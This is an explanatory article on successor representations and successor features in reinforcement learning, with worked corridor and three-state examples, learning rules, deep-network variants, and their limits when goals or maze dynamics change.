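# Successor representations and successor features: predictions of the future kept separate from reward

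## Reward, value and knowledge of the world in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring it reward. The agent may be a program that plays a board game, a robot, or a neuroscientist's simulation of a rat in a maze. Methods differ in what the agent keeps from its experience. Some store estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Others store a model of how the world responds to actions and use it to compute those estimates when the agent has to choose. The successor representation is an intermediate method that stores predictions of which situations the agent will encounter later.

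The difference matters mainly when the goal changes. An agent that has learned to reach the kitchen in a building has seen most of the corridors that lead to the exit, but it may have stored that experience in a form that only helps it reach the kitchen.

### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a square in a maze, and takes an action a. The dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that this action leads to state s′, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A task is one reward function in an environment with fixed dynamics, so two tasks in the same maze might have food in different places but would have the same walls.

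In this setting, the reward function defines the goal. This assumes the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by a goal. Some goals are awkward to express this way. For example, it is hard to tell from any single state or step whether a player in the video game Minecraft has sheared a sheep to obtain wool.

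Agents care about more than the next reward, so the quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, keeps the sum finite and favours reaching a reward sooner. One can also read it as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about 20 steps ahead.

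The value function Vπ(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π. The action-value function Qπ(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows π from then on. Action values are the more convenient of the two for making choices, because the agent can simply compare the numbers for the actions open to it. The two functions are tied together by the Bellman equation, which replaces an endless sum with a single step:

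Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and Vπ(s′) is the average of Qπ(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the policy would choose there. An action's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For the best possible policy, whose values are written V∗ and Q∗, a maximum over actions replaces the average. Conventions vary slightly; *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), for example, counts the reward of the state the agent arrives in, which moves the sums along by one step.

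Murphy illustrates these quantities with a corridor of three squares and an exit at each end. The agent can step up or down. Entering the bottom exit brings a reward of 1, every other move brings 0, and either exit ends the walk. With γ = 0.9, stepping down from square 3, next to the bottom exit, is worth 1. Stepping down from square 2 is worth 0.9, because the reward is one step further away, and stepping down from square 1 is worth 0.81.

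### Learning a prediction from the next prediction

An agent that knows the dynamics can solve the Bellman equation directly. Most agents do not know them, but they can use temporal-difference (TD) learning to estimate values from raw experience. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained the principle with the example of a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose he gives a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learning method waits until Saturday to compare Monday's forecast with the actual weather. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

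For values, the procedure runs as follows. The agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r. It computes the TD error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the gap between its old estimate and a fresh one that includes a step of real experience. It then shifts the old estimate part of the way, V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ, where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* ranks this as the most central and novel idea in the field.

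Temporal-difference (TD) methods correct a prediction using a later prediction, without waiting for the true outcome. Sutton illustrated the advantage with a board game in which a player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from it into one that has lost 90% of the time in long experience, and then happens to win. A method that learns only from outcomes rates the unfamiliar position as good because the player won, while a TD method rates it as bad because it led to a bad position. The TD rating is the sounder inference, since the win was luck. When the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for each state, TD estimates converge on the correct values under suitable conditions, but Murphy warns that they can diverge when a neural network or another nonlinear function replaces the table.

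The drawback is that the effect of a reward spreads slowly to earlier states. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts with all values at zero, η is 1, and it walks down from square 1 repeatedly. The first walk corrects only the value of square 3. The second gives square 2 its value of 0.9, and the third corrects square 1. In a large maze with a small learning rate, the same process takes very many visits.

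TD methods can predict quantities other than reward. Sutton presented them as a way to predict arbitrary events, and thought their use inside goal-seeking programs, such as Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers player, had obscured this generality.

### Finished values or a one-step model

An agent that learns values by TD and acts on them is model-free. It stores a value for each action in each state and chooses the action with the largest value in its current state. It does not represent where its actions lead. A model-based agent learns a one-step model, which estimates the dynamics and the immediate rewards, and uses it to compute long-run values by planning.

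Planning can take a lot of computation. A standard method, value iteration, applies the Bellman equation with its maximum to every state repeatedly until the values settle. Carvalho and colleagues give the number of operations in one sweep as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is about four million for a maze of 1,000 squares and four actions. Each sweep is guaranteed to shrink the largest error only by the factor γ, so with γ = 0.95 it takes about 90 sweeps to guarantee a hundredfold reduction. An agent can save computation by searching forward only from its current state, as chess and Go programs do, but it must still search before it moves, whereas a model-free agent uses values it has already learned.

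Planning makes the model-based agent flexible. If someone moves the food or blocks a passage, only one or a few entries in the agent's one-step model change, and the next round of planning applies the consequences to every state. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that this is a difference in kind, which would remain however fast the model-free agent learned. Once the model-based agent has learned of the change where it occurred, it can choose correctly from a distant starting point on the first attempt. The model-free agent must generally first travel from that starting point to the place where the change occurred, so that new TD errors can propagate back.

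The corridor shows what goes wrong with the stored numbers. Keep the squares, the exits and γ = 0.9 as they were, and move the reward from the bottom exit to the top one. The optimal action values before and after are these:

| Square and action | Reward at the bottom exit | Reward at the top exit |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1, up | 0 | 1 |
| Square 1, down | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Square 2, up | 0.729 | 0.9 |
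| Square 2, down | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Square 3, up | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Square 3, down | 1 | 0 |

Four of the six numbers change. The other two stay the same only because the corridor is symmetrical, and they are now the values of different walks. For example, the 0.81 for stepping down from square 1 was the value of carrying on to the bottom exit, but is now the value of stepping down, turning round and leaving at the top. An agent that holds only the middle column cannot calculate the right-hand one, even though it has walked the corridor many times and the corridor has not changed.

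The algebra makes the reason plain. For a fixed policy in a world with finitely many states, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations, one for each state. Write v for the list of values, r for the list of rewards, I for the identity matrix and T for the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows its policy. Then

v = r + γTv, and so v = (I − γT)⁻¹r.

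If rewards depend only on the state, the goal affects value only through r, while the dynamics and the agent's later choices both affect it through T. A model-free agent stores v, which combines all three into one number per state, or Q, which has one number per action in each state. A change in the goal, the dynamics or the agent's later choices can therefore make every stored number wrong at once, and the agent can't work out from those numbers how much each of the three contributed.

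An agent could keep a separate set of action values for each goal it might have. That would work for a short list of goals known in advance, but each added goal lengthens learning dramatically, as *Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* points out. The agent would also have no action values for an unforeseen goal.

### Three senses of changing the goal without relearning

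When the reward changes, a model-based agent with an accurate model and unlimited time can swap in the new reward function and plan again. It is harder to say how much an agent can do with a new reward using only a small calculation on what it has already stored. The agent must still find out what the new reward is, by being told or by sampling it. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) rule out further training, planning and "substantial computation" once the new reward arrives, though they concede that the last of these is vague. Their strictest standard is a calculation that requires no more computation as the number of stored behaviours grows. They place searching through a stored collection in what they call a fuzzy region.

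Within those limits, "changing the goal" can mean at least three things, and claims for a method often hold for only some of these meanings.

The most modest use is scoring an existing policy under a new goal. Given a new reward function, the agent can immediately compute how much return the policy would earn. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) calls this generalized policy evaluation. Suppose the agent in the corridor has stored the policy "always step down" and the reward moves to the top exit. The correct score is then 0 from every square. The agent can tell from this score that it should not follow the old policy, but it still needs a new one.

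A stronger sense is acting at least as well as any stored policy. This rests on the policy improvement theorem, a classical result. If an agent correctly scores each action under a policy and then takes the highest-scoring action in each state, the new policy is at least as good as the original in every state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem from one policy to a set of policies, a result called generalized policy improvement. The guarantee is relative to the stored policies, so if they are all useless for the new goal, the resulting policy may be useless too. In the corridor, suppose the agent scores each first step by assuming that it will always step down afterward. Stepping up from square 1 scores 1, because it leads straight out of the top exit, and every other step scores 0. The improved policy therefore finds the reward from square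 1, but it has no reason to prefer up to down from squares 2 and 3.

The most demanding sense is acting optimally for any new goal. Di Ventura and colleagues take this as the objective of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains without knowing its later tasks and must then have a policy ready for each. In the corridor, the optimal policy walks up from every square and gets returns of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from squares 1, 2 and 3. The improved policy gets 1 from square 1 and, if it breaks ties by stepping down, 0 from the other two.

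An agent can close that gap by repeating the improvement. The second round changes the policy's move from square 2 to up, and the third does the same for square 3. But each round must begin by evaluating the policy from the previous round, which the agent has never followed and has no stored predictions about.

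## The successor representation and successor features

The successor representation (SR) is the matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ in the formula v = (I − γT)⁻¹r. Because this matrix is separate from the rewards r, an agent that stored it instead of the values v could compute new values whenever the goal changed by multiplying it by the new rewards. The SR was introduced to reinforcement learning to answer the slightly different question of which states an agent should treat as alike.

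### States with similar futures

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) examines how an agent should apply what it learns about one state to others. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state has to visit each state to learn about it. If it instead describes states by shared properties, such as map coordinates, it can apply what it learns about one square of a maze to nearby squares. This usually helps, but not across walls. Two squares on opposite sides of a wall have almost the same coordinates, but the path between them may be long, so a reward next to one may be far from the other.

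Dayan proposed that generalization between two states should depend on how similar their successors are, meaning the states that tend to follow them. A good description of a state would then be a prediction of where the agent will go from it. Dayan showed that TD learning can produce such descriptions and illustrated this with a navigation task.

The main elements appeared three years earlier in Dayan's *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, which simulated an agent looking for a goal on a grid with a barrier. The agent began with one input unit for each location, active only when the agent was there. Dayan added a second set of units, each of which learned to predict how often the agent would be at one particular location in the future, with later visits counting for less. For an agent at location (3, 3), the prediction is high for the adjacent location (3, 4) and low for the distant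 location (7, 11). Locations (1, 6) and (2, 6) are also adjacent, but the barrier runs between them, so the prediction from one to the other is lower than for ordinary neighbours.

Learning these predictions requires no reward. Rats that wander through an empty maze learn almost as much about it as rats that find food there, which psychologists call latent learning. An agent that learns only values would learn nothing from the empty maze. Sutton had proposed that the agent build a one-step model and practise on imaginary moves. Dayan used prediction units to avoid building a complete map. In one condition, the agent first explored for 6,000 steps without reinforcement. Dayan reported that learning to reach the goal improved significantly when the agent used the predictions as an extra input.

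### The table of future visits

The definition assumes a fixed policy. T is again the table of one-step transition probabilities under that policy. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, T³ gives them for three, and so on. The successor representation adds these tables together, with a discount for each step:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

The first term, the identity matrix I, counts the agent's current visit to its state. The second equality follows because multiplying the sum by γT produces the same sum without its first term. So γTM = M − I, and rearranging gives (I − γT)M = I.

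The entry M(s, s′), called the occupancy of s′ from s, is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) describes it as the expected discounted time that a path starting at s spends in s′. Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* that the row for s shows which states the agent is likely to visit from s, while the column for s′ shows which starting states are likely to lead to s′. If the process never ends, every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is always in some state.

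Mathematicians knew about the successor representation before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it. *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* (Gershman, Moore and colleagues, 2012) notes that it is essentially the "fundamental matrix" from the theory of Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the current one.

To get from visits to values, take the return and group its terms by state. Each visit to s′ after t steps contributes γᵗ times the reward r(s′). All the visits to s′ together therefore contribute r(s′) multiplied by the discounted number of visits, and the expected value of that number is M(s, s′). Summing over states gives

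V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′), or v = Mr.

This derivation does not require r to be a reward. Gershman and colleagues state the result for any quantity with a fixed value in each state, so the same table could predict an agent's expected noise exposure or fuel use.

The equation also connects the table to Dayan's question about generalization. If an agent describes each state by its row of M, the state's value is a weighted sum of the numbers in that row, with the rewards as weights. Two states with similar rows must therefore have similar values, as long as the rewards are not too large. Two squares on opposite sides of a long wall can have very different rows, so the agent will not confuse them.

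In a maze of 1,000 squares, computing the value of one square takes 1,000 multiplications, without search or repeated sweeps. But the table needs more memory than a list of state values, with a million entries instead of 1,000. To choose between actions, the agent needs an even larger table, M(s, a, s′), which gives the expected number of visits to s′ after taking action a in s and then following the policy. Multiplying its rows by the rewards gives action values in the same way.

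### A three-state example

Suppose state A always leads to B, B always leads to C, and C always leads back to itself. Let γ be 0.5. An agent that starts in A is there once, with weight 1. One step later it is in B, with weight 0.5. From the second step on it is in C, with weights 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + …, which add up to 0.5. The row for A is therefore (1, 0.5, 0.5). The other rows follow in the same way, and each row adds up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

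| Starting state | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Value if rewards are (0, 0, 1) | Value if rewards are (0, 3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

If the reward is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, the values of the states are the third column of the table of visits. If the reward then changes to 3 in B and −1 in C, the value of A becomes 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. The same calculation gives 2 for B and −2 for C, so C goes from the best state to the worst. The agent computes these new values without taking a step or changing M.

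The Bellman equation gives the same result, with 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for A and 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 for B.

The numbers in published tables depend on when the count begins. Gershman and colleagues start it at the next state, as do Carvalho and colleagues, so their table is T(I − γT)⁻¹ and the row for A in this example would be (0, 1, 1). Multiplying that row by the discount of 0.5 and adding 1 for the present visit to A gives back (1, 0.5, 0.5). Under their convention, an agent collects a reward on arriving in a state, so A would have a value of 2 under the second set of rewards. The two versions contain the same information, but their entries are not directly comparable.

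### Learning the table from experience

An agent that does not know the dynamics could estimate T first and then invert the matrix, but Gershman and colleagues regard the inversion as expensive. TD learning avoids it. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, it adjusts its estimate for every possible future state j:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

The term 1(s = j) equals 1 if j is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise. It replaces the reward in the ordinary TD error, so the agent counts visits instead of adding up rewards. The next term, γM(s′, j), is the discounted number of visits to j that the agent expects from its new state. As in value learning, subtracting the old estimate gives the prediction error, and η is the learning rate. This rule produces an error for every state j at each step, rather than the single error of value learning, so one move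 updates a whole row of M.

In the three-state example, suppose all entries start at zero, η is 1, and the agent repeatedly walks from A to B to C, then steps from C to itself once before starting again. After the first walk, each state's row contains only the present visit to that state, so the row for A is (1, 0, 0). The second walk changes it to (1, 0.5, 0), because the row for B now contains a visit to B. The entry for C first becomes nonzero on the third walk, when the row becomes (1, 0.5, 0.25), and further walks bring that entry closer to 0.5.

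Predictions of visits therefore spread backward one step at a time, just as values do. With the successor representation, the agent goes through this process once for a given policy instead of repeating it for each new set of rewards, though the process itself is no faster.

A common refinement speeds up the spread by keeping an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states, so that one move can correct the rows of several states. Gershman and colleagues illustrate it with one sequence from a different process, A, B, B, B, B, A, C. The first move raises the prediction of B from A. The repeated visits to B keep raising it because A is still in the trace, even though the agent has not moved from A to B again. When C follows A, the prediction of B from A falls.

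### Features in place of states

A table with a row and a column for every state is practical only when there are few enough states to list. A robot that receives camera images may never see exactly the same image twice, so counting visits to each image would be useless. Successor features (SFs) replace visits to states with amounts of measurable properties that many states share.

The formulation in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* begins with an assumption about rewards. Each transition from s to s′ by action a has a list of d base features, φ(s, a, s′), and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

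r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The reward weights w define the goal. One of the paper's examples is a producer whose production line is stable but whose prices vary considerably. The features would be the quantities of each good and the weights would be their prices, so a change in market prices would give a new w. Another example is an animal that values food and water differently depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty.

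Write r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards on successive steps and φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ for the features. For an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, the action value is

Qπ(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …]

= E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w

= ψπ(s, a) · w

where E stands for the expected value. The second line substitutes the assumption about rewards. The third takes w outside the expectation, which is legitimate because the weights are the same at every step. What remains inside is the expected discounted sum of each feature, and these d numbers are the successor features ψ. For the producer, ψ would be the discounted quantity of each good that a given way of running the factory will yield, and multiplying by current prices gives its worth.

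The successor representation is the special case in which the features identify the state. In this one-hot coding, each state has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The weights are then the rewards of the states, the discounted sum of features is the discounted count of visits, and ψ is a row of M. In the three-state example, w would be (0, 3, −1) for the second set of rewards. The general definition attaches features to transitions, so its one-hot version counts how often the agent will make each possible transition. If only a few transitions can bring a reward, the agent needs features only for those.

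Using fewer features makes the prediction problem smaller but limits which rewards can be represented. Suppose A is lit, B is wet, and C is both lit and wet. With one feature for light and one for water, the successor features are (1.5, 1) for A, (1, 2) for B and (2, 2) for C. An agent that gains 1 from light and loses 1 from water can use these pairs to compute the values 0.5, −1 and 0. But no pair of weights can produce the rewards (0, 3, −1), because the reward in C must equal the sum of the rewards in A and B.

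Successor features also obey a Bellman equation:

ψπ(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψπ(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that the policy chooses in s′. This is the ordinary equation for action values with features in the place of rewards. Each component of ψ is what the action value would be if the agent's reward were that one feature. An agent can therefore learn ψ with any method that learns values, by running it on d features at once. Sutton's view of TD learning as a way to predict arbitrary events, and not only reward, applies directly here.

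The weights are easier to learn. The agent observes the features and the reward on each step, so it can use ordinary regression to find the w that best predicts the reward from the features. It does not have to wait for consequences to spread backward through a chain of states. If the rewards contain no noise and fit the assumption exactly, d sufficiently varied observations determine all d weights. The agent can therefore learn a new goal from little data, provided it encounters the informative rewards.

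Gershman and colleagues credit White's work in 1995 with a version of the extension from states to features. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* also acknowledges that the decomposition had appeared before under other names. The paper's larger contribution was to combine this decomposition with generalized policy improvement.

### Learning features, predictions and weights together

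The derivation takes the features φ as given. In video games or robotics, the agent may receive only pixels and must then learn the features, their discounted sums and the weights. Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues were among the first to learn all three with deep neural networks (*Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

The system has four parts. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, turns each frame into a feature vector φ. A second network takes φ and predicts the successor features for each action. A linear layer with weights w estimates the immediate reward as φ · w. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the original image from φ.

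Training minimizes three errors. The reward error, (r − φ · w)², favours features that predict reward when weighted by w. The reconstruction error compares the decoder's image with the real one, which discourages the encoder from discarding details that distinguish states but don't affect the current reward. The TD error for successor features is the squared difference between φ(s) + γψ(s′, a′) and ψ(s, a), where a′ is the action with the highest value ψ · w in the next state. Because a′ depends on w, the policy keeps changing during training, and the predictions have to change with it.

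Kulkarni and colleagues alternated between two updates. They first adjusted the features, the weights and the decoder, then held these fixed while adjusting the successor network, so that the TD error would not alter the features. They also computed the target for the TD error from an older copy of the successor network, which they refreshed at intervals. Deep Q-networks (DQN) had already used a similar technique to stabilize the learning of action values.

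The system matched DQN in a grid maze and was competitive with it in a four-room map built with the engine of the video game *Doom*. In the maze, the agent lost 0.5 on each step and 1 for stepping on water, and gained 1 at the goal. In the *Doom* map, it lost 0.01 per step and gained 1 for collecting an item in another room. Separating the predictions from the rewards therefore did little harm to performance on these tasks, although both were simple.

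Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the separation of predictions from reward. After training in the grid maze, they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 3 and updated only the reward weights, w. The estimated value of the best action at the starting corner, far from the goal, quickly moved to its new level. A model-free agent would have had to pass the change back along the route. Because the goal stayed in the same place, the old route was still sensible. The experiment therefore showed that new weights could correct the value of existing behaviour, but not whether they could produce different behaviour.

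Kulkarni and colleagues named learning discriminative features as one of the main problems with their system. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) explains that if φ and ψ are trained together on the TD error alone, the networks can reduce this error to zero by giving every state the same features. For example, with γ = 0.5, let φ be 1 and ψ be 2 in every state. Then φ + γψ − ψ = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, whatever the agent does. The prediction is correct, since an agent that meets one unit of a feature on every step accumulates a discounted total of 2. But the features are useless, because φ · w is equal in every state and no choice of weights can give one state a higher reward than another.

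The decoder in the 2016 system guards against this collapse, but Chua and colleagues found that training with a reconstruction error can interfere with learning the task. They dropped both the decoder and the TD error on the feature vector. Their method fits w to the observed rewards and trains ψ so that the product ψ · w satisfies the Bellman equation for action values. Constant features no longer give zero error, because rewards differ between states. In grid mazes and three-dimensional rooms where two tasks alternated, their agent learned later tasks faster than DQN and than versions with reconstruction or similar constraints.

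Chua and colleagues give a proof that minimizing their two errors also minimizes the original one. But ψ · w is a single number, and for any given w, many different vectors ψ produce the same number. Good predictions on one task are therefore weak evidence that ψ will give the right values when w changes. Tests with changed rewards are more informative.

Researchers still use the 2016 architecture as a model of animal learning. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) let simulated agents explore a maze for 50 trials that ended at an unrewarded goal location, then placed a reward there for 50 more. These agents learned to reach the goal faster than agents rewarded from the first trial, much as in Dayan's 1990 simulation. The features φ were fixed in advance, either as one-hot codes or as the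 output of a pretrained image network, so the collapse that Chua and colleagues describe cannot occur.

### One policy under any reward

If the predictions are exact and the features can express the new reward, multiplying the predictions by the new reward's weights gives exact values for the policy the agent based its predictions on. This is the first of the three senses of changing the goal, scoring an existing policy. The values are exact even if nobody anticipated the reward, but they apply only to that policy.

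Dayan noticed in 1990 that the predictions depend on the policy. While the agent wandered at random, its predictions formed a smooth hump around its current location, cut off at the barrier. After 2,000 rewarded iterations, the agent walked almost straight to the goal, and the hump had shrunk to a track along the route. Predictions for locations off the track were approaching zero, and the prediction for a location k steps along it was approaching γᵏ. Dayan called this a severe limitation because the information about the grid's layout disappeared as the agent improved, along with most of the benefit of the prediction units.

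An agent can still use re-scored predictions to choose a better action. Carvalho and colleagues describe the new values as a good first guess that will typically improve on the old ones, even though the best policy for the new reward may be different. Suppose the agent in the three-state example can also choose to stay in state B, and the rewards are again (0, 3, −1). Its policy is to move on to C, which gives B a value of 2. If it has also stored the predictions for staying once and then moving on, (0, 1.5, 0.5), it can calculate that staying once is worth 4 and will choose to stay. Staying in B permanently would be worth 6, but the agent has no stored predictions for that policy.

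## What successor predictions leave out: other policies and changed dynamics

The agent in the last example underrated staying in state B but still chose to stay. In other environments the same kind of error leads to a bad choice.

### A good route that the old policy missed

Suppose an agent starts in state A. Action b leads to state B, and action c leads to state Z, where the walk ends. From B, going up ends the walk at X and going down ends it at Y. The walk has at most two steps, so rewards need no discount. The reward is 10 for entering X, 0 for Y and 4 for Z. The agent learns the best policy, which is to take b and then go up, and stores its predictions under that policy. Then the rewards change to 0 for X and 10 for Y, while Z stays at 4.

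| First step, then the old policy | States the agent expects to enter | Score under the old rewards | Score under the new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A, b | B, X | 10 | 0 |
| From A, c | Z | 4 | 4 |
| From B, up | X | 10 | 0 |
| From B, down | Y | 0 | 10 |

With the new rewards, the agent scores b at 0 and c at 4. It takes c and collects 4, although b followed by down would have earned 10. The stored predictions are correct, since an agent that took b and then went up would get nothing. The agent would even choose down if it started at B. But its score for b at A is still based on going up afterwards.

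Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, trace the difficulty to the fact that the best action now depends on the best action in the next state, which depends on the best action in the state after that. The successor representation avoids this problem by holding all later choices fixed, so that computing values takes only a multiplication. These values are wrong when a new reward should change one of those later choices.

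Predictions based on random choices would help here, because an agent that expected to go up or down from B with equal probability would score b at 5 and prefer it to c. But if Z were worth 6, the same agent would take c and again miss the 10. Piray and Daw point out that one can construct a problem like this to defeat any fixed policy. Storing predictions for several policies, as generalized policy improvement does, helps only if one of those policies goes down at B.

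Russek and colleagues simulated the failure in a grid maze. Their agent first learned to walk to a reward from two starting points. They then placed it on a larger reward in the bottom right corner, so that it learned what was there without walking to it. From one of the starting points, the agent still headed for the smaller reward. A version that recomputed its successor table from a one-step model before each choice also failed, because it predicted its future actions from its past behaviour. Accurate knowledge of the dynamics is therefore not enough if the agent combines it with an outdated policy. Researchers have also tested people on tasks with this structure.

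### A head start after the goal moves

An agent that keeps learning can correct its predictions after a change of goal, and the old predictions may speed this up. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman measured the benefit on a 10 by 10 grid in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and it slipped sideways on 5% of moves. They compared successor features with fitted Q-iteration, a model-free method that learns action values from batches of experience. Both methods had a separate entry for every state and action, so neither had to compress anything.

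With a single fixed goal, the agent with successor features learned more slowly, because it had to learn the rewards before it could form good values. It did better when the goal moved. In the main test, the goal moved to the next of the grid's four corners every 100 episodes, and the agent always started in the opposite corner, at least 18 steps away. Over the whole run, episodes averaged 34.50 steps with successor features and 99.46 with fitted Q-iteration.

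Both agents acted entirely at random in the first episode with a new goal, and the share of random actions then fell gradually towards 10%. In another run, Lehnert and colleagues held that share at 30% throughout. The agent with successor features learned the first goal, but repeatedly ran out of time after the goal moved, and recovered only when a goal like the first one returned. That run also differed in that the goal moved every 400 episodes and episodes ended after 200 steps instead of 4,000. The shorter limit gave the agent less time to find the new goal by chance, so the constant exploration rate may not fully explain the failure.

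Lehnert and colleagues attributed the failure to policy dependence and illustrated it with two tasks that have the same transitions but different rewards for two of those transitions. The best policy is to choose action a in every state in the first task, and to choose b in state 2 and a everywhere else in the second. The best action in state 1 is therefore the same in both tasks, but its successor features differ because they include what the agent will encounter after state 2. An agent that moves from one task to the other must relearn its predictions for state 1 as well, even though its behavior there doesn't change.

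They concluded that successor features are "an unsuitable choice" for transfer between tasks with different optimal policies. That seems too strong, given that their agent needed about a third as many steps as the agent they compared it with. Keeping the learned successor features also worked much better than discarding them in another test, where the start and goal moved by only one cell. The old successor features gave the agent a better starting point for learning, but it had to keep revising its predictions to get these results, and its prediction error rose and fell throughout the main test. The experiments used only one set of successor features at a time, so they don't show how an agent with several stored policies would have done.

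### Recovering the dynamics from the predictions

An agent with a one-step model could have planned its way to the 10 at Y. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation as a compilation of the transition table that discards information about individual transitions. In a finite world, though, whether a successor table loses any of the model's information depends on which table the agent stores.

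Take the larger table, with a row M(s, a, ·) for each action in each state. Write eₛ for a row of zeros with a 1 in the place of s, and p(· | s, a) for the row of probabilities of the next state. The agent is in s now, and from the next state onward it follows its policy, whose predictions are the rows of M. Therefore

M(s, a, ·) = eₛ + γ p(· | s, a) M.

Subtracting eₛ and dividing by γ leaves p(· | s, a) M, which is an average of the rows of M, weighted by how likely each next state is. Since M is the inverse of I − γT, multiplying by I − γT removes it:

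p(· | s, a) = (M(s, a, ·) − eₛ)(I − γT)/γ.

The agent doesn't need to have stored T separately. If it knows its own policy, it can average the rows M(s, a, ·) over the actions it would take to get M, then invert M to get I − γT. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) states the result as a one-to-one correspondence between the actions' transition tables and their successor tables.

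In the three-state example from the previous section, with γ = 0.5, the stored row for staying once in B and then moving on was (0, 1.5, 0.5). Subtracting the present visit to B leaves (0, 0.5, 0.5), and dividing by γ gives (0, 1, 1). This is the row of M for state B, so the action must lead back to B. If the action had led to B half the time and to C the other half, the result would have been the average of the rows for B and C, (0, 0.5, 1.5).

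The smaller table, with one row per state, contains less information. It determines T, the transitions under the agent's policy, but not the effects of actions the policy never takes. For example, the row for B is (0, 1, 1) whether or not the agent could have stayed in B.

By this reasoning, the agent that got 4 had all the information it needed to get 10. Its stored rows implied that b leads to B and that going down from B leads to Y. It failed because it multiplied those rows by the new rewards instead of working out the transitions from them and planning.

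Unpacking takes a lot of computation, however. In a maze of 1,000 squares, inverting M by standard elimination takes on the order of a billion operations. The agent would then still have to plan, which takes about 90 sweeps of value iteration, or about 360 million operations, in a maze of that size. Errors in a learned table are a further problem. With γ = 0.95, each row of M sums to 20 while the probabilities sum to 1, so a 1% error in a row amounts to 0.2 visits, which is large compared with a probability. An agent that intends to plan is better off storing the one-step model from the start.

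With a short list of features, the information may be lost altogether. In the same three-state example, A and C were lit and B was dark, and the successor feature for light was 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Suppose that in some other state, one action always leads to A and another leads to B or C with equal probability. Both have an expected successor feature of 1.5 in the next state, so the agent stores the same number for each. That number is enough to predict how much light the old policy will encounter, but an agent planning a new route could not tell from it which states either action leads to. In general, d features give d equations for the probabilities of all the possible next states, so 10 features are far too few to determine those probabilities in a maze of 1,000 squares.

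### A blocked corridor

Even an agent that stores the full table can make wrong predictions after the dynamics change. Suppose an agent always walks right along a row of ten squares, starting from square 1, and a barrier then appears between squares 5 and 6. In a one-step model, only the result of stepping right from square 5 changes. In the successor table, the predicted visits from each of squares 1 to 5 to each of squares 6 to 10, 25 numbers in all, should drop to zero. If the agent learns of the barrier only by bumping into it at square 5, TD learning corrects the five numbers in that square's row but leaves the other 20 unchanged, so the agent still expects to reach square 10 when it starts again from square 1.

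Russek and colleagues produced this failure in a simulation of Edward Tolman's detour task for rats. They repeatedly placed the agent next to a new barrier until it learned that the way was blocked. When it returned to the start, it headed for the barrier instead of taking the open detour. The same agent had no difficulty when a reward appeared in a maze it had explored at random, because it only had to learn new weights.

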